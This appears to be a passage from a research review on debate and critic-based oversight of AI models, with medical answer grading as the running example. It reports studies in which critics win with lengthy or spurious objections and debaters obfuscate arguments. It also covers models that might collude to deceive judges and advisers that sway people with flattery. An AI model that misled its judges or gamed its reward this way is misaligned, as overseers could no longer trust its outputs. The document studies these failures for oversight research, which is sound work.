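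When few answers are harmful, a lay judge who believed every critique could raise more false alarms than correct ones. This is a realistic concern in medicine, where Li and colleagues report that model judges sometimes fabricate flaws.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weak judge. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, another copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For three of the five pairs of models, the judge's macro-F1 was 7 to 16 percentage points higher than when it heard only the first model defend its solution. The judge accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message rather than from later rounds of argument.

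In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critique. In one of these two, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can measure whether it is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its objections. A critic would probably know more than a lay grader of medical answers, but the grader might be unable to check its objections.

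A critic also can't report a danger it doesn't know about, and *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) warns that models from the same family share knowledge gaps. This limits debates between two copies of one model too. Telling a debater to argue that a reply is unsafe may make it recall a rule it would otherwise overlook, but can't supply a rule it never learned.

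Critics may also limit the damage from training on a weak judge's scores. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to solve maths problems while a weaker model judged its solutions. In one version, the same model also wrote critiques and earned a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones during training without critiques, but kept its accuracy for much longer with them. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7% with critiques and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

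This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. The paper also cites similar experiments by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Training a critic to persuade a weak judge can therefore teach it to mislead the judge, which is the problem the critic was supposed to solve.

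### Checking an answer claim by claim

A developer can also split a long answer into claims for the judge to check one at a time. This makes each decision easier and lets experts concentrate on claims where a mistake would be dangerous, such as drug doses. The web-search tool that Farrow and colleagues tested worked this way.

However, small error rates add up. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly reject at least one claim in 46% of answers that contain 20 true claims.

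Omissions are the larger problem, since the fever reply would pass every check. Splitting the reply up could make the danger harder to notice, because a judge who sees only a sentence about light clothing might never see the baby's age.

One remedy is to list what a safe answer to the question must contain, then look for each item. Expert-written rubrics do this for questions the experts have seen in advance. For new questions, a model has to write the list, and a similar method still missed most of the omissions in tests by Fox and colleagues. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* leaves open whether model judges can assess completeness as well as skilled clinicians.

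Another approach is to break down the argument for the answer rather than its text. In a recursive debate, the debaters split a large claim into smaller ones until they reach one that the judge can decide. The debater defending the fever reply would have to claim that home care is enough for this baby. The opponent could challenge that claim, and the debate could narrow to whether a seven-week-old with a temperature of 38.5°C needs to see a doctor urgently. This would turn the reply's omission into a false statement, which is much easier to check.

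Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, describe this kind of splitting as a promising way to help people judge harder problems. Their theoretical work addresses the risk that a dishonest debater will make an argument so complicated that the judge can't find the faulty step. In medicine, a debater might defend a wrong treatment with a long chain of plausible claims about physiology, and even an honest opponent might struggle to show a lay judge where the argument fails.

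### Wider gaps between judge and model

Help that works today may not work when models are further ahead of their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare skill. If a debater's rating in the debate game is higher than the judge's by some gap, the chance that the judge succeeds is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

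Equal ratings therefore give the judge a 50% chance, and a judge rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance. Each model also had a separate rating for general ability from Chatbot Arena. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating a given judge. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests a good judge could withstand very persuasive debaters.

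Their estimates for larger gaps are less encouraging. They calculated how often oversight would succeed if trusted models supervised stronger ones, in several steps where that helped. For a model 400 points above the first judge in general ability, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. A judge choosing at random would succeed 50% of the time, so debate would provide almost no protection.

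The estimate extrapolates from trends measured in simple games, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which replies people like. The estimate could also be too optimistic, because the experiment assumed that the debaters would genuinely oppose each other, and advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

A very small gap between the judge and the debaters can also make debate useless, because the debaters have little to teach the judge. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. Lay people don't fit this pattern neatly, since they were probably furthest behind the debaters but still seemed to benefit.

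### Whether truth has the advantage

The main objection to all this help is that a judge who can't check an argument may choose the more persuasive one. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formalize this by scoring a debate's design on the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. If a false answer can be the most persuasive, better debaters won't necessarily lead the judge to the truth.

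Evidence from conversations with a single adviser supports the objection. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants showed no sign of having learned which adviser to trust. Of the model's tactics, flattery was the most closely associated with success.

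Lay graders of medical answers usually get no such feedback about whether a reply was dangerous. But this study used deliberately difficult questions. People in a preliminary test answered only 47% correctly, so most participants had little knowledge to help them resist a false argument. Truth did have an advantage when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

The reply to the objection is that an honest opponent can expose the flaw. Rahman and colleagues found that participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage grew as the debaters improved. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found an advantage for the truth, but no clear trend on tasks where nothing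 was hidden from the judge.

Small models can be much easier to mislead. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) ran one-round debates with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters as debaters and judges. False arguments could persuade the judge to reject a truthful answer, often with high confidence.

An opponent in a debate is most convincing when it knows about a flaw in the answer and can point to evidence that the judge can verify. For example, an opponent that finds the guideline on fever in young babies can show a lay judge why the answer is dangerous. But if the danger depends on clinical judgement, the lay judge may still have to choose between two arguments by how they sound.

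The opponent also has to argue well. Khan and colleagues found that human judges most often chose wrongly because the debater with the right answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. If training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing, as it did in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the opponent will need to get better at exposing them.
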